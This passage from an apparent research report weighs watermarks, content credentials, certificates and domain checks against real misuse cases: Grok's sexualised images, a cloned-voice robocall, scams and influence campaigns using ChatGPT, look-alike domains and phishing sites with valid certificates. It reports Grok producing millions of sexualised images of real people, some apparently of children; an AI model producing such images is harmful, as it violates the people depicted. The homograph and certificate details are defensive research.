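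The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the nonprofit took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok generated in that period, and its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. It also estimated that 23,000 of the 3 million showed children. That estimate rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could add to the error. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that the nonprofit did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented. Some of the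 3 million may therefore show invented people, or users who asked for a picture of themselves.

Grok's own account posted these images, so everyone could see where they came from. Grok was also adding a machine-readable mark to its pictures when auditors tested it in early 2025. A perfect label would have added nothing to what readers already knew about the images' origin, and the women were harmed anyway. X restricted the feature on 14 January, although Engadget reports that the separate Grok app still undressed people. The British regulator Ofcom had already opened an investigation (Nolan, 2026, *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes*), and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January. The Commission wanted to know whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok on its platform, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s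 Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

Grok's users were a different group from the offenders who ban cloud services from their forums. Many were presumably closer to the careless users and casual deceivers described earlier. Typing a reply was much easier for them than installing a model, and they used the hosted service in huge numbers once it stopped refusing. This suggests that refusals affect people's choice of tools for sexual images more than marks do.

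In January 2026, an offender posted 16 images to a dark web forum and said that xAI's Grok Imagine had made them. The Internet Watch Foundation found that three were illegal under British law, but could not verify where they came from. A watermark that outsiders could read might have confirmed the claim and given regulators firmer evidence about xAI's safeguards.

### A cloned voice on the telephone

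On 21 January 2024, two days before the Democratic presidential primary in New Hampshire, an automated calling company placed 9,581 calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told potential voters to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, traced the calls to a political consultant, Steve Kramer, and fined him $6 million. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician, at 8:57 one morning. The acquaintance used the website of ElevenLabs, a commercial voice service, and sent back two versions at 10:13 for $150.

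A watermark in the recording would have been little use to the voters. They had no file to upload, so the phone company or the handset would have had to check for the watermark during the call. The watermark would also have had to survive the sound quality of a phone line. The next day, which was the day before the vote, news organisations reported that the voice appeared to be fake, and the White House confirmed that it was.

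Investigators also found Kramer without a watermark, by tracing the calls from one phone company to the next until they reached his order. Pindrop, a voice-security company, separately concluded from the recording that ElevenLabs' software had produced it, which matched what the magician told NBC News. A watermark might have identified the service sooner, but at best it would have led to the magician's ElevenLabs account, and only if the company had kept a record linking the watermark to that account.

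American phone companies already run a provenance scheme called STIR/SHAKEN. The company that puts a call onto the network signs the caller's number and rates how much it knows about the caller and the number. A call should get an "A" only if the company can identify the customer and has verified that the customer may use that number. "B" means that it knows the customer but has not verified the number, and "C" means that it has no relationship with the caller.

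Kramer's calls displayed the number of a New Hampshire campaigner who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom originated 3,978 of the calls. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) accuses it of giving spoofed calls an A, which made other phone companies less likely to block them or flag them as suspicious. The cryptography worked, but the A it protected was false. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that Lingo later settled for $1 million, half the penalty the FCC had proposed. Lingo also agreed to give an A only to calls from numbers it had supplied to the caller.

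The case is unusually well documented, but it is a single political stunt, so it can't show which voice tools most fraudsters use. It does show that a commercial service was good enough for a caller who wanted to deceive thousands of people, and that he saw no need for a tool that was harder to trace.

### Scams in private chats

Some organised fraudsters have also been willing to use a service that keeps records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very probably run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface. Social media advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating service. The chatbot sent them to Telegram, where staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing them for larger and larger payments. Some workers also asked ChatGPT for tax advice and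 gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI thinks the scheme was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, though its main evidence is what the scammers typed.

By the reasoning in the earlier insurance example, a gang would switch to an unmarked model once enough marks are read. Here nobody was checking for marks, so the gang did not have that reason to switch. OpenAI closed the gang's accounts because of what it saw in its own logs.

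Watermarking the text would probably not have protected the victims. Most chat messages are too short for a detector to classify, and a victim would have had to suspect fraud, copy the messages out of Telegram and find a detector. Even now, OpenAI's text watermark is opt-in for API customers, so the scammers would have to choose to watermark their own chatbot's messages.

Provenance checks can help more with pictures. In a second scheme, people posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams, and used OpenAI's models to make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. A wary victim who received the original file of such a card could now use OpenAI's public checking tool to discover that AI had made it. But someone could forge the same card in ordinary photo-editing software. Looking the lawyer up in the state's official register would expose both versions.

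### Influence campaigns

OpenAI's reports also contain the clearest example of a user moving away from a hosted service. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on a campaign that was clearly the same one and had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

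The user's other reports mentioned local use of open-weight models, and one said that teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it did find online posts that matched the Takaichi campaign and did not appear to come from its own models. OpenAI could describe the local models only because one official repeatedly used ChatGPT for help with paperwork.

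Other operators have made the opposite choice. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments and make cartoons attacking American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so the operators used VPNs to disguise their location, even though they could have downloaded a capable Chinese model. OpenAI says it cannot tell why they chose ChatGPT.

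Some groups use several tools for one job. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that an operator in Russia used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be for another company's video model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a group OpenAI had already banned was connected to an operation that Anthropic had exposed. In the Russian case, any watermark or provenance data in the finished video would depend on the video model, because the ChatGPT prompts would leave no trace in it.

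Labels probably would not have made much difference to these campaigns. X can now recognise and label a cartoon made with ChatGPT, but readers can already see that a cartoon is a drawing, and many honest people use AI to draw one. Operators in China deceived readers about who was speaking by posing as American workers, students and mothers, and an AI label on their pictures would not reveal that.

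One account in the Takaichi campaign posted five cartoons on the art site Pixiv and labeled four of them as AI-generated. The account could hardly have lost an audience by volunteering this label, since no picture from the campaign on Pixiv drew more than 108 views. In a Russian campaign, some posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same AI-generated batch received almost none. OpenAI attributes such differences mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted the content.

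The main material in a Russian campaign from 2026 was mostly copied from existing articles rather than generated by AI. The operators used ChatGPT to promote a supposed research institute, which claimed to be based in Israel and published an index that flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere, some with the wrong author's name. A watermark detector would have correctly found no watermark in articles that people had written, and a content credential from the original publisher would not have survived the copying.

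The Chinese official's reports also described dozens of accounts on X that copied the name and picture of a dissident, Hui Bo. When OpenAI's investigators searched for him, the copies came up first and his real account was not among the top results. This kind of imitation, like the copied news sites covered in the next section, works without AI-generated content.

### What published cases leave out

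Nearly every influence campaign described here involves ChatGPT because OpenAI investigates its own users and publishes what it finds. Nobody keeps equivalent records for a model running on a private computer. Suppose 1,000 groups run such campaigns, half with hosted services and half with local models. If AI companies catch one in five of the hosted groups, and outside researchers identify the tool in one in fifty of the local cases, the public will read about 100 hosted cases and 10 local ones. Hosted services will appear to account for 91% of campaigns when they account for 50%.

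The records can also be biased the other way, because a search of Civitai can find only downloadable models, and analysts who watch dark web forums will mostly see offenders who are careful about being traced.

| Source | What it counted | How the cases came to light | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | 34,439 celebrity models | Search of a site for downloadable models | Hosted services; models shared privately |
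| Internet Watch Foundation | 8,029 pictures and videos | Public reports and analysts' own searches | Encrypted and offline collections; synthetic items with no sign of AI |
| Engadget, on Grok | 20,000 sampled images | Images from one hosted service | Every other tool |
| FCC | One campaign of 9,581 calls | Complaints and phone records | Calls that nobody reports |
| OpenAI, three reports in 2026 | Ten operations | Activity on OpenAI's own accounts | Groups that never used ChatGPT |

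OpenAI also decides which cases to publish. It has a commercial interest in showing that it polices its service, and it presents its work as a defence of "democratic AI" against authoritarian misuse. These are reasons not to treat the ten published operations as a fair sample, even of the misuse on OpenAI's own service. The cases may still be accurate, and OpenAI admits that it cannot confirm several things.

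For these reasons, nobody can work out from the published cases what share of deceivers use participating generators. The one-in-five share used in the previous section's coverage estimate is therefore still a guess, and the true share probably differs a lot between blackmailers, phone fraudsters and government propagandists.

Although the case records are a biased sample, they show that some governments and criminal gangs use hosted services that keep logs, so those services have real misuse to mark and stop. They also show that other offenders deliberately avoid such services, and that at least one campaign went ahead after a hosted model refused to help.

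Changes within a single source are also more informative than comparisons between sources. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, which made better pictures than earlier open-weight models. By December, 44% of the Flux add-ons on the site imitated identifiable people. The Internet Watch Foundation links the 2025 rise in abuse videos to the spread of open-source video models. Both changes fit the prediction that people will adopt an unmarked tool once it is good enough, although neither source shows how many had previously used a marked one.

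## Field measurements of look-alike domains and homograph attacks

The accounts that copied Hui Bo's name and picture deceived people without using AI or breaking into anything. Look-alike web addresses work the same way. Researchers have been counting them for two decades, which has produced the longest record of what attackers do when a trusted source is hard to break into but easy to imitate.

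### How a second "apple" gets an address

When someone types a domain name such as apple.com, the browser looks up its numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), a worldwide directory, and connects to the computer at that address. The right-hand part of a name determines who controls it. Apple has registered "apple" under the ending ".com", so it also controls any name ending in ".apple.com", such as support.apple.com. It does not control apple.example.com, which belongs to whoever owns example.com, and it owns "apple" under another ending only if it has registered that too.

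Registrars sell domain names, often for a few dollars a year. They generally check whether a name is taken, but not whether the buyer has any right to a brand it resembles. In *A Reexamination of Internationalized Domain Names*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2018) asked the registrar GoDaddy for ten names that closely resembled those of popular sites, and it approved all ten.

Domain names could originally contain only the letters a to z, digits and hyphens. Internationalised domain names (IDNs) also allow Chinese, Arabic, Cyrillic and many other characters from Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. The Latin "a" is number 0061 and the Cyrillic "а" is number 0430. They look the same in most fonts, but computers treat them as different characters.

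The DNS still handles only the original characters, so software uses Punycode to translate each IDN into them. Punycode keeps the ordinary letters, encodes the others along with their positions, and puts "xn--" at the front. Farsight Security, which collects DNS data, gives the example of "аррӏе.com", in which all five letters of "apple" are Cyrillic. In Punycode it becomes xn--80ak6aa92e.com, which the DNS treats as unrelated to apple.com. In April 2017, a researcher used this trick to show a nearly perfect imitation of Apple's address in Chrome.

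Holgers, Watson and Gribble (2006) point out in *Cutting through the Confusion* that an attacker can imitate PayPal's domain using only Latin letters, by registering paypai.com and writing it in an email as "paypaI.com", because a capital i looks like a lowercase L in many fonts. The Cyrillic "р" also closely resembles the Latin "p".

In all these cases the attacker owns a properly registered name and can do whatever any owner can, including getting a valid security certificate for it. (The next section covers certificates and the rules browsers use to display such names.) Apart from homographs, there are three common kinds of look-alike domain. The table uses YouTube as the target, and most of its examples come from *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2017).

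| Kind of look-alike | Example | How a victim usually gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Homograph | Y0UTUBE.com, with a zero | Misreads a link |
| Misspelling | youtubee.com | Types the address wrongly |
| Added words | youtube-login.com | Follows a link in a message or advert |
| Different ending | "youtube" under an ending other than .com | Follows a link, or guesses the ending |

An attacker who registers a misspelled domain name can wait for typing mistakes. Nobody types "-login" by accident, so an attacker who adds words to a name has to bring people to the site.

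### Counting homographs

Holgers and colleagues recorded the web requests of 828 computers in a university computer science department for nine days. They then searched for registered domain names that someone could confuse with those of the visited sites, and found 237. A similar search based on the world's 500 most popular sites found 162. Only 12% of the names in the first group and 15% in the second used Unicode characters outside the basic set. The rest relied on swaps such as a capital i for a small L.

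About 45% of the sites showed adverts. Only 1.3% copied the real site. These were parodies or warnings about homograph attacks, and none tried to collect sensitive information. None of the 828 computers visited any of the look-alikes, but with a sample of this size, the true rate could still have been as high as one computer in about 280 over nine days. Computer scientists may also be more careful than other people.

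Liu and colleagues used a much larger source, the registries' own lists of domain names. In September and October 2017, they scanned 154 million names, including 1.47 million IDNs. Their program drew each IDN as an image and compared it with images of the 1,000 most popular names. It found 1,516 IDNs that closely resembled a popular name, including 91 that looked identical to one. At least one of three blocklists of known malicious sites included 100 of the 1,516 (6.6%).

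Those 100 made up less than 2% of the 6,241 IDNs on the blocklists. Many of the others were Chinese names that imitated no brand and advertised online gambling, which is illegal in China.

The next large count, from May 2019, covered only .com names. *ShamFinder* (Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues, 2019) found 3,280 homographs of the 10,000 most popular .com sites among 955,512 IDNs. The researchers looked for imitations of ten times as many sites as the 2017 count did, so the higher total doesn't show that homographs had doubled. One blocklist, which the security community had compiled over several years, contained 242 of the 3,280 names (7.4%), while Google's contained 13 (0.4%). The share of look-alikes counted as malicious can therefore vary almost twentyfold depending on the blocklist.

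A single domain can also matter more than thousands of others. Suzuki and colleagues found an active phishing site that imitated gmail.com and had 615,447 lookups in their sample of DNS traffic. The domain döviz.com came second, with 127,417 lookups. It counted as a homograph of doviz.com, but "döviz" is the Turkish word for foreign currency, and the site was a web portal.

In *It's Not What It Looks Like*, Quinkert, Lauinger and colleagues (2019) found almost 3,000 homograph domains imitating technology companies and banks over eight months. They checked the sites daily for more than five months and saw several phishing operations and scams. In *DomainScouter*, Chiba, Hasegawa and colleagues (2019) searched 4.4 million internationalized domain names under 570 top-level domains. They found many deceptive names that imitated non-English brands or combined a homograph with another trick. A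 search for copies of well-known English names would miss many of these.

In *A Case of Identity*, Yazdani, van der Toorn and Sperotto (2020) used daily DNS measurements from January 2018 to November 2019 to find IDNs that resembled any other registered name, not only popular ones. They compared the two names' technical records to judge whether both had the same owner. They marked 53,323 IDNs as suspicious, and 337 (0.63%) appeared on a blocklist. The percentage is low partly because of the method. If two honest businesses owned café.com and cafe.com, the accented name would probably count as suspicious.

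All these studies except the first counted registered names, which may have few or no visitors. Nadler (2020), in *Watch Your Step*, examined which names people's devices looked up. Nadler worked at Akamai, an internet infrastructure company that handles DNS traffic for millions of devices. Over 32 days, 29,071 devices looked up at least one of 6,670 homographs, which is at most about 1.5% of the devices if "millions" means at least two million. Some lookups may have been automatic, since browsers can look up links before anyone clicks them. Nadler did not report how many of the sites were harmful.

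Another company, Farsight, counted far more homographs. It found 116,113 for 125 brands in three months, according to Domain Incite's *Research finds homograph attacks on big brands rife*. That is about 930 per brand, compared with 1.5 per site in the study by Liu and colleagues. Growth could hardly explain a 600-fold difference, so the two counts must be based on very different definitions or sources. Both companies also sell services that protect against such attacks or help find them.

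### Misspellings and added words

For *Seven Months' Worth of Mistakes* (2015), Agten, Joosen and colleagues visited misspelled addresses of the 500 most popular sites every day from April to October 2013. They generated 28,179 possible misspellings, using typing mistakes such as a doubled letter or a missing dot after "www", and 17,172 of them led to a web page at least once. Of the 500 sites, 477 had at least one misspelling that the researchers classed as malicious.

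Their broad definition of "malicious" included pages that showed only adverts, which made up half of all the pages they collected, and names that were merely for sale. Scams, meaning pages that tried to get people to enter personal details or download harmful software, made up 2.4%. They found no phishing pages aimed at the three banks in their sample, although each bank had more than 40 active misspelled domains that could have started hosting one at any time.

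Kintis and colleagues searched 468 billion DNS records from 2011 to 2016 for domain names that combine one of 268 trademarks with other words, and found 2.7 million. On a typical day, they saw almost a hundred times as many of these names as misspellings of the same brands.

Some of the 2.7 million domains had nothing to do with the brands whose names they contained. The researchers left out Apple because of names like applejuice.com, but they kept Amazon, and thousands of unrelated sites have "amazon" in their names. Of the pages they classified, 13.4% were malicious. Most of these merely used a brand's popularity to sell something. Phishing and other attempts to trick visitors, such as fake surveys, made up about 1.9% of all classified pages.

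Added words can make a false address more convincing by suggesting what the site is for. One phishing site used bankofamerica-com-login-sys-update-online.com. The words most often added to the names of political brands included "president", "vote" and "elect". Companies have made the problem worse by using such names themselves. PayPal, for example, advertised prepaid cards at paypal-prepaid.com, which taught customers that an address with "paypal" in it was probably genuine.

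### Exact copies are rare

| Study | Period | Kind of look-alike | Names found | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holgers and colleagues | Nine days, published 2006 | Homographs, mostly without Unicode | 237 and 162 | 1.3% copied the real site, none to steal data |
| Liu and colleagues | September–October 2017 | IDN homographs | 1,516 | 6.6% on a blocklist |
| Suzuki and colleagues | May 2019 | IDN homographs | 3,280 | 0.2% to 7.4%, depending on the blocklist |
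| Yazdani and colleagues | January 2018–November 2019 | IDN homographs of any name | 53,323 | 0.6% on a blocklist |
| Agten and colleagues | April–October 2013 | Misspellings | 17,172 | 2.4% of pages were scams |
| Kintis and colleagues | 2011–2016 | Added words | 2.7 million | 1.9% of pages tried to trick visitors |

The studies used such different methods that small differences between the rows mean little. But the gap between a few thousand homographs and 2.7 million domain names with added words is too large for the differences in method to explain, particularly as Kintis and colleagues looked at only 268 brands.

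Many homograph domains are still unregistered. Liu and colleagues changed single characters in the domain names of the 1,000 most popular sites and generated 42,671 names that closely resembled the originals. Only 237 of them, about one in 180, were registered.

Homographs are also rare in reports of actual phishing. Slides from a meeting of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the DNS, cite research in which only 219 of 298,000 phishing reports involved an IDN. That is about one in 1,400, and not all of the 219 will have been homographs. Victims may be less likely to notice and report a perfect copy, but they would have to be hundreds of times less likely for homographs to make up even a fifth of all phishing.

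Browsers now show many homographs in their "xn--" form, which makes them less useful to attackers, but homographs were already rare in 2006. A simpler explanation for their rarity is that attackers don't need a perfect copy. If youtube-login.com fools enough people, a copy of youtube.com with Cyrillic letters adds little. Similarly, an attacker with a good enough unmarked model doesn't need to remove watermarks. The evidence from look-alike domains therefore suggests that defences against the most sophisticated imitation may leave most deception unaffected.

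### How long look-alikes last

The homographs found by Liu and colleagues had been active for 789 days on average, measured from the first DNS lookup to the last. In the study by Kintis and colleagues, almost 60% of the abusive names appeared in DNS records over more than 1,000 days.

These figures describe how long a name was in use, which may be much longer than the attack lasted. A name may show adverts for two years and host a phishing page for one afternoon. Some of the longest-lived homographs belonged to people who used them to teach others about the danger. The DNS may also still receive requests for a malicious name after a security company has taken control of it.

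A count taken at one moment also overrepresents long-lived names. Suppose attackers register ten names every day, of which nine last ten days and one lasts 1,000 days. On any given day, 90 short-lived names and 1,000 long-lived ones will be active, so 92% of active names will be long-lived, although only 10% of registrations are. This bias affects the average of 789 days, because Liu and colleagues started from a list of names that existed in autumn 2017.

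Daily observation avoids some of these problems. Quinkert and colleagues found that some phishing and scam campaigns stayed active for several months. Agten and colleagues found that legitimate owners gained only about three misspelled domains a week from squatters and lost about two a week to them. Squatters held about 10,500 such domains on an average day, so at a net gain of one a week, the legitimate owners would need about 200 years to recover them all.

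### Who owns them

Most look-alikes are idle or show adverts. Of the 1,647 homographs that responded when Suzuki and colleagues contacted them, 42% were for sale or "parked", meaning the owner had filled the page with adverts while waiting for a use or a buyer. When Liu and colleagues examined 100 homographs by hand, 34 led to no working page, 30 were parked or for sale, and one was a clear attack that imitated the Chinese payment service Alipay. The owners of idle names may be speculators hoping the brand will buy them out, but they could also sell to a criminal.

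A company can keep a look-alike out of other people's hands by registering it first. Few companies had done much of this:

- Liu and colleagues could identify only 73 of the 1,516 homographs as defensive registrations. Google owned 19 of the 121 that imitated it, while Facebook owned none of 98 and Apple none of 39.
- Suzuki and colleagues found 178 among the 1,647 active homographs, or 11%.
- Of the 500 popular sites that Agten and colleagues studied, 156 had registered at least one misspelling. The Huffington Post had the most, with 57.

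The first figure is probably too low, because ownership records were available for only 1,111 of the names and many of these hid the owner's identity.

A more recent study suggests that registering a small number of well-chosen names can still help. *The Guardians of Name Street* (2025) found 19,523 defensive registrations by 447 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Almost 200 of the companies had fewer than ten. But the specialist firms that many companies hire for this work had registered the names that would receive most of the potential traffic. Registering a few names works best against misspellings, since some typing mistakes are much more common than others.

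The cost of blocking look-alikes by registering them depends on the kind. The 42,671 one-character homographs, the rarest kind, average about 43 per site, so at $10 a name, a company could register all of its own for about $430 a year. Names with added words, the most common kind, are too numerous for a company to buy. If an attacker can choose from 1,000 plausible words, put the word before or after the brand, use a hyphen or not, and pick one of 1,000 endings, there are four million possible names. Registering them all would cost $40 million a year, and the attacker could still use two words.

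### Taking names back

A trademark owner can also try to recover a domain name that someone else has registered. Under the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy, a panel can transfer the name without a court case if the name is confusingly similar to the trademark, the registrant has no legitimate interest in it, and the registrant is acting in bad faith.

The largest provider of these panels is the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. WIPO (2026) reports that it handled more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year, and more than 80,000 over 25 years. The margin was small, with 6,282 cases in 2025, 6,168 in 2024 and 6,192 in 2023, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* reports that decisions across all five providers fell very slightly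 that year.

These figures reflect how often brand owners thought a name was worth a formal dispute, so they are a poor guide to the number of attacks. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted about a million phishing attacks in the first three months of 2025. Many of those did not use a look-alike domain, and registrars and hosting companies can remove a phishing site much faster than a panel can decide a case. Even so, several thousand disputes a year cannot keep up with millions of names. The brand owner also has to find each name, prepare a complaint and pay a fee, while the attacker can register a replacement for a few dollars.

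### Doppelganger

In 2022, social media users in several European countries began to see links to fake articles on clones of the websites of Der Spiegel, Bild, the Guardian and other news outlets. The articles criticised Ukraine and Western support for it. The pages copied the outlets' logos and layout, and many of their links led to the real sites. EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, exposed the campaign that September and named it Doppelganger. By then the operators had cloned at least 17 outlets. Meta removed a network of accounts that had promoted the clones and spent about $105,000 on advertising.

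The campaign continued with new addresses. In September 2024, the US Justice Department seized 32 domains and attributed the campaign to Russian companies working under the direction of the Russian presidential administration. Some domains belonged to invented news brands, and others imitated real ones, such as lemonde.ltd for lemonde.fr, washingtonpost.pm for washingtonpost.com, and fox-news.top for foxnews.com. None of these contains a Cyrillic letter. The operators mostly simply kept the outlet's name and changed the ending.

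The attackers did not have to break into an outlet's website or steal a signing key. If all these outlets had already been using content credentials, their signatures would have remained secure.

Those signatures could even have helped the operators. If Le Monde had signed all its photographs, the operators could have copied one from the real site, with its credential intact, and placed it above a fake article. A reader who checked the photograph would have found a valid signature from Le Monde, which did publish the picture, but the signature would not have covered the article's text or the page's address.

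Le Monde could prevent this by signing whole articles, with the text and pictures bound together. The operators would then have to publish their articles unsigned, but only readers who knew that Le Monde signed its articles and thought to check would notice. Someone who has followed a link from an advert and sees a familiar logo has little reason to check.

Marks on AI output would not have exposed the clones either. OpenAI reported in 2024 that people linked to Doppelganger had used its models to translate articles and write comments. A watermark might have shown that AI was used in the wording, but not who published the article.

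A social network is in a better position than its users because it can check every link automatically. It could look for pages that display Le Monde's logo without Le Monde's signature. But if it can recognise the logo, it could also check whether the page is at lemonde.fr, which does not require content credentials.

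## Field measurements of what certificates, browser rules and email authentication stopped

Website certificates and email authentication let software confirm which domain, such as lemonde.fr, a page or message came from. They are provenance schemes too, and much older than content credentials. Both are now widely used, and fraudsters have had years to adapt to them.

### A valid certificate for a false address

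Suppose a fraudster has bought youtube-login.com and wants a certificate for it. They create a pair of keys and apply to an issuer such as Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues certificates free and automatically. The issuer's software sends them a random string to publish at the domain. It then checks that the string is there, to confirm that they control the domain, and signs a certificate linking their public key to youtube-login.com.

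When a victim follows a link to the site, the browser checks that it accepts the issuer, that the certificate names the domain in the address bar, and that the server has the matching private key. All three checks pass, so the browser opens an encrypted HTTPS connection. The fraudster could not have obtained a certificate for youtube.com, because they cannot publish a string on that domain. Someone intercepting traffic in a café could not obtain one either, so certificates do stop strangers from posing as the exact site a person asked for.

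Let's Encrypt issues only these "domain-validated" certificates. Its executive director explained that such a certificate links a key to a domain but doesn't show who runs the site or whether it is safe (Aas, 2015, *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*). Aas thought issuers were badly placed to police fraud, because they don't see what a site displays and the content can change long after they issue the certificate. If one issuer refuses, an attacker can try another, so refusals are only as effective as the laxest issuer's checks. Even so, Let's Encrypt checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites until January 2019.

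The security company Netcraft thought issuers could do more. In the first three months of 2017, it blocked phishing attacks on more than 47,500 sites with valid certificates, 96% of them issued by Let's Encrypt and Comodo. Many of the fraudulent sites could be recognised by their names. The SSL Store's *PayPal Phishing Certificates Far More Prevalent Than Previously Thought* counted 15,270 Let's Encrypt certificates containing the word "PayPal" between January 2016 and early March 2017. The SSL Store sells certificates, so it had a commercial reason to criticise Let's Encrypt, which issues them free. But phishing sites had used 99.5% of the 988 such certificates in its earlier count.

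An automatic ban on names containing "paypal" would have blocked these and PayPal's own paypal-prepaid.com, but not onlinecheckdevice.live. A phisher bought that name on 31 January 2018 and immediately used it for an imitation of PayPal, with a certificate from Let's Encrypt.

### Phishing sites adopt HTTPS

That example comes from the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2017* (2018), published by the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body. APWG's reports include a data series from the security company PhishLabs on how many phishing sites use HTTPS.

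| Quarter | Phishing sites with HTTPS |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2016 | Under 3% |
| Third quarter of 2017 | Almost 25% |
| Second quarter of 2018 | More than a third |
| Third quarter of 2019 | 68% |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | 74% |
| First quarter of 2021 | 83% |
| Second quarter of 2021 | 82% |

The 2018 figure is from APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2018*, and both 2019 figures are from APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2019* (2020).

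Some of this rise followed the rest of the web. By 2017, desktop Chrome users loaded more than half of their pages over HTTPS, and phishers who break into an honest site can also use its certificate. But when PhishLabs looked at HTTPS attacks on two of the most imitated brands that year, nearly three quarters were on domains that attackers had registered themselves. PhishLabs says attackers have reason to want HTTPS because it makes a site look legitimate, matches the site they are copying, and makes some browsers less likely to flag or block the page. The last reason suggests that penalising sites without certificates encouraged phishers to get them.

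As a result, HTTPS became a much weaker sign that a site was honest. Suppose that 10% of the links in someone's spam folder lead to phishing sites, and that 50% of honest sites used HTTPS in 2016 and 95% did in 2021. Seeing HTTPS would have lowered the chance that a site was phishing from 10% to under 1% in 2016, but only to about 9% in 2021. A site without HTTPS in 2021 would have had a 27% chance of being a phishing site.

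Phishing did not decline as certificates spread. APWG counted about 191,000 phishing sites in the third quarter of 2017 and about 612,000 in the first quarter of 2021, but it changed its counting method between those dates, so the real increase may be smaller. Some phishers also operated without HTTPS. In Brazil, only 56% of the phishing sites found in early 2021 used it, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021* (2021).

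Certificate details don't identify phishers either. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) compared 762 phishing domains under Denmark's .dk ending with 1,260 popular domains and 2,000 little-visited ones. The researchers found certificates for 35% of the phishing domains, 43% of the little-visited ones and 88% of the popular ones, though their database was incomplete.

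Let's Encrypt and Google Trust Services, which both offer free certificates, issued 87% of the phishing certificates. But Let's Encrypt alone issued 88% of the certificates for little-visited domains. About 94% of phishing certificates and 95% of those for little-visited domains were valid for roughly three months. A filter that distrusted free, short-lived certificates would therefore mostly affect small honest sites.

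### "Stripe, Inc" of Kentucky

Extended validation (EV) certificates were meant to show people which company ran a site. The issuer checks that the company legally exists, and browsers used to display its name prominently by the address. In 2017, the researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and got an EV certificate for it from Comodo. The well-known payment processor of the same name is incorporated in Delaware. Typewritten's *Final part of phishing with EV* explains that each US state runs its own company register, so a company's exclusive right to a name applies only within that state.

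Carroll needed less than an hour and about $177 to get an Extended Validation certificate, according to Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018). At the time, Apple's Safari browser replaced the web address of a site with such a certificate with the company name. Willison's *Extended Validation is Broken* quotes Carroll's point that an attacker therefore would not even need a convincing domain.

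Comodo had followed the rules in issuing the certificate, but the industry struggled to decide whether Carroll could keep it. Comodo revoked it in March 2018, at least four months after issuing it. Comodo CA (2018) later apologised, called the revocation an error, and said Carroll had made "no known attempts to deceive" with the certificate. In April, another issuer, GoDaddy, gave the same Kentucky company a second EV certificate and revoked it within about a day of public complaints.

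The complaints started a long argument on a Mozilla mailing list, in a thread Hardeman (2018) titled *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*. Hardeman thought the certificate was misleading because anyone who knows the name "Stripe" expects the payment company. Others replied that every fact in the certificate was true and that company names are not unique. Ryan Sleevi asked whether a small company could lose its certificate whenever a more popular company with the same name wanted one. EV certificates had no formal procedure for such disputes like the one for domain names. Hardeman suggested that issuers publish each application in advance so that others could object.

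Rowley and Hollebeek, writing for DigiCert, say the company already had a partial check, which flagged any request for an EV certificate in a name that another of its customers used. But they accepted that the rules allowed researchers to obtain certificates in the names of Stripe and Cloudflare, and an attacker could also go to a different issuer.

In December 2017, CyberScoop's *It's easy to fake Extended Validation certificates, research shows* reported no known use of the trick by criminals. More than three years later, PhishLabs found 11 phishing sites with EV certificates in one quarter, all of them legitimate sites that attackers had hacked. It found two more in the next quarter, also hacked, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2021* (2021). EV checks may have kept criminals out, but criminals also had little to gain from an EV certificate, because a free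 certificate was good enough for most phishing and browsers had been removing details from the EV display. The absence of abuse is therefore weak evidence of how well EV would have stood up if people had relied on it.

The name a checking tool displays beside a content credential could cause the same confusion. Nearly all the names on today's C2PA list belong to makers of hardware and software, but if thousands of news organisations obtain their own certificates, some will have the same or similar names. A newspaper called the *Herald* in one country cannot stop someone from founding another *Herald* elsewhere.

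### Email that passes every check

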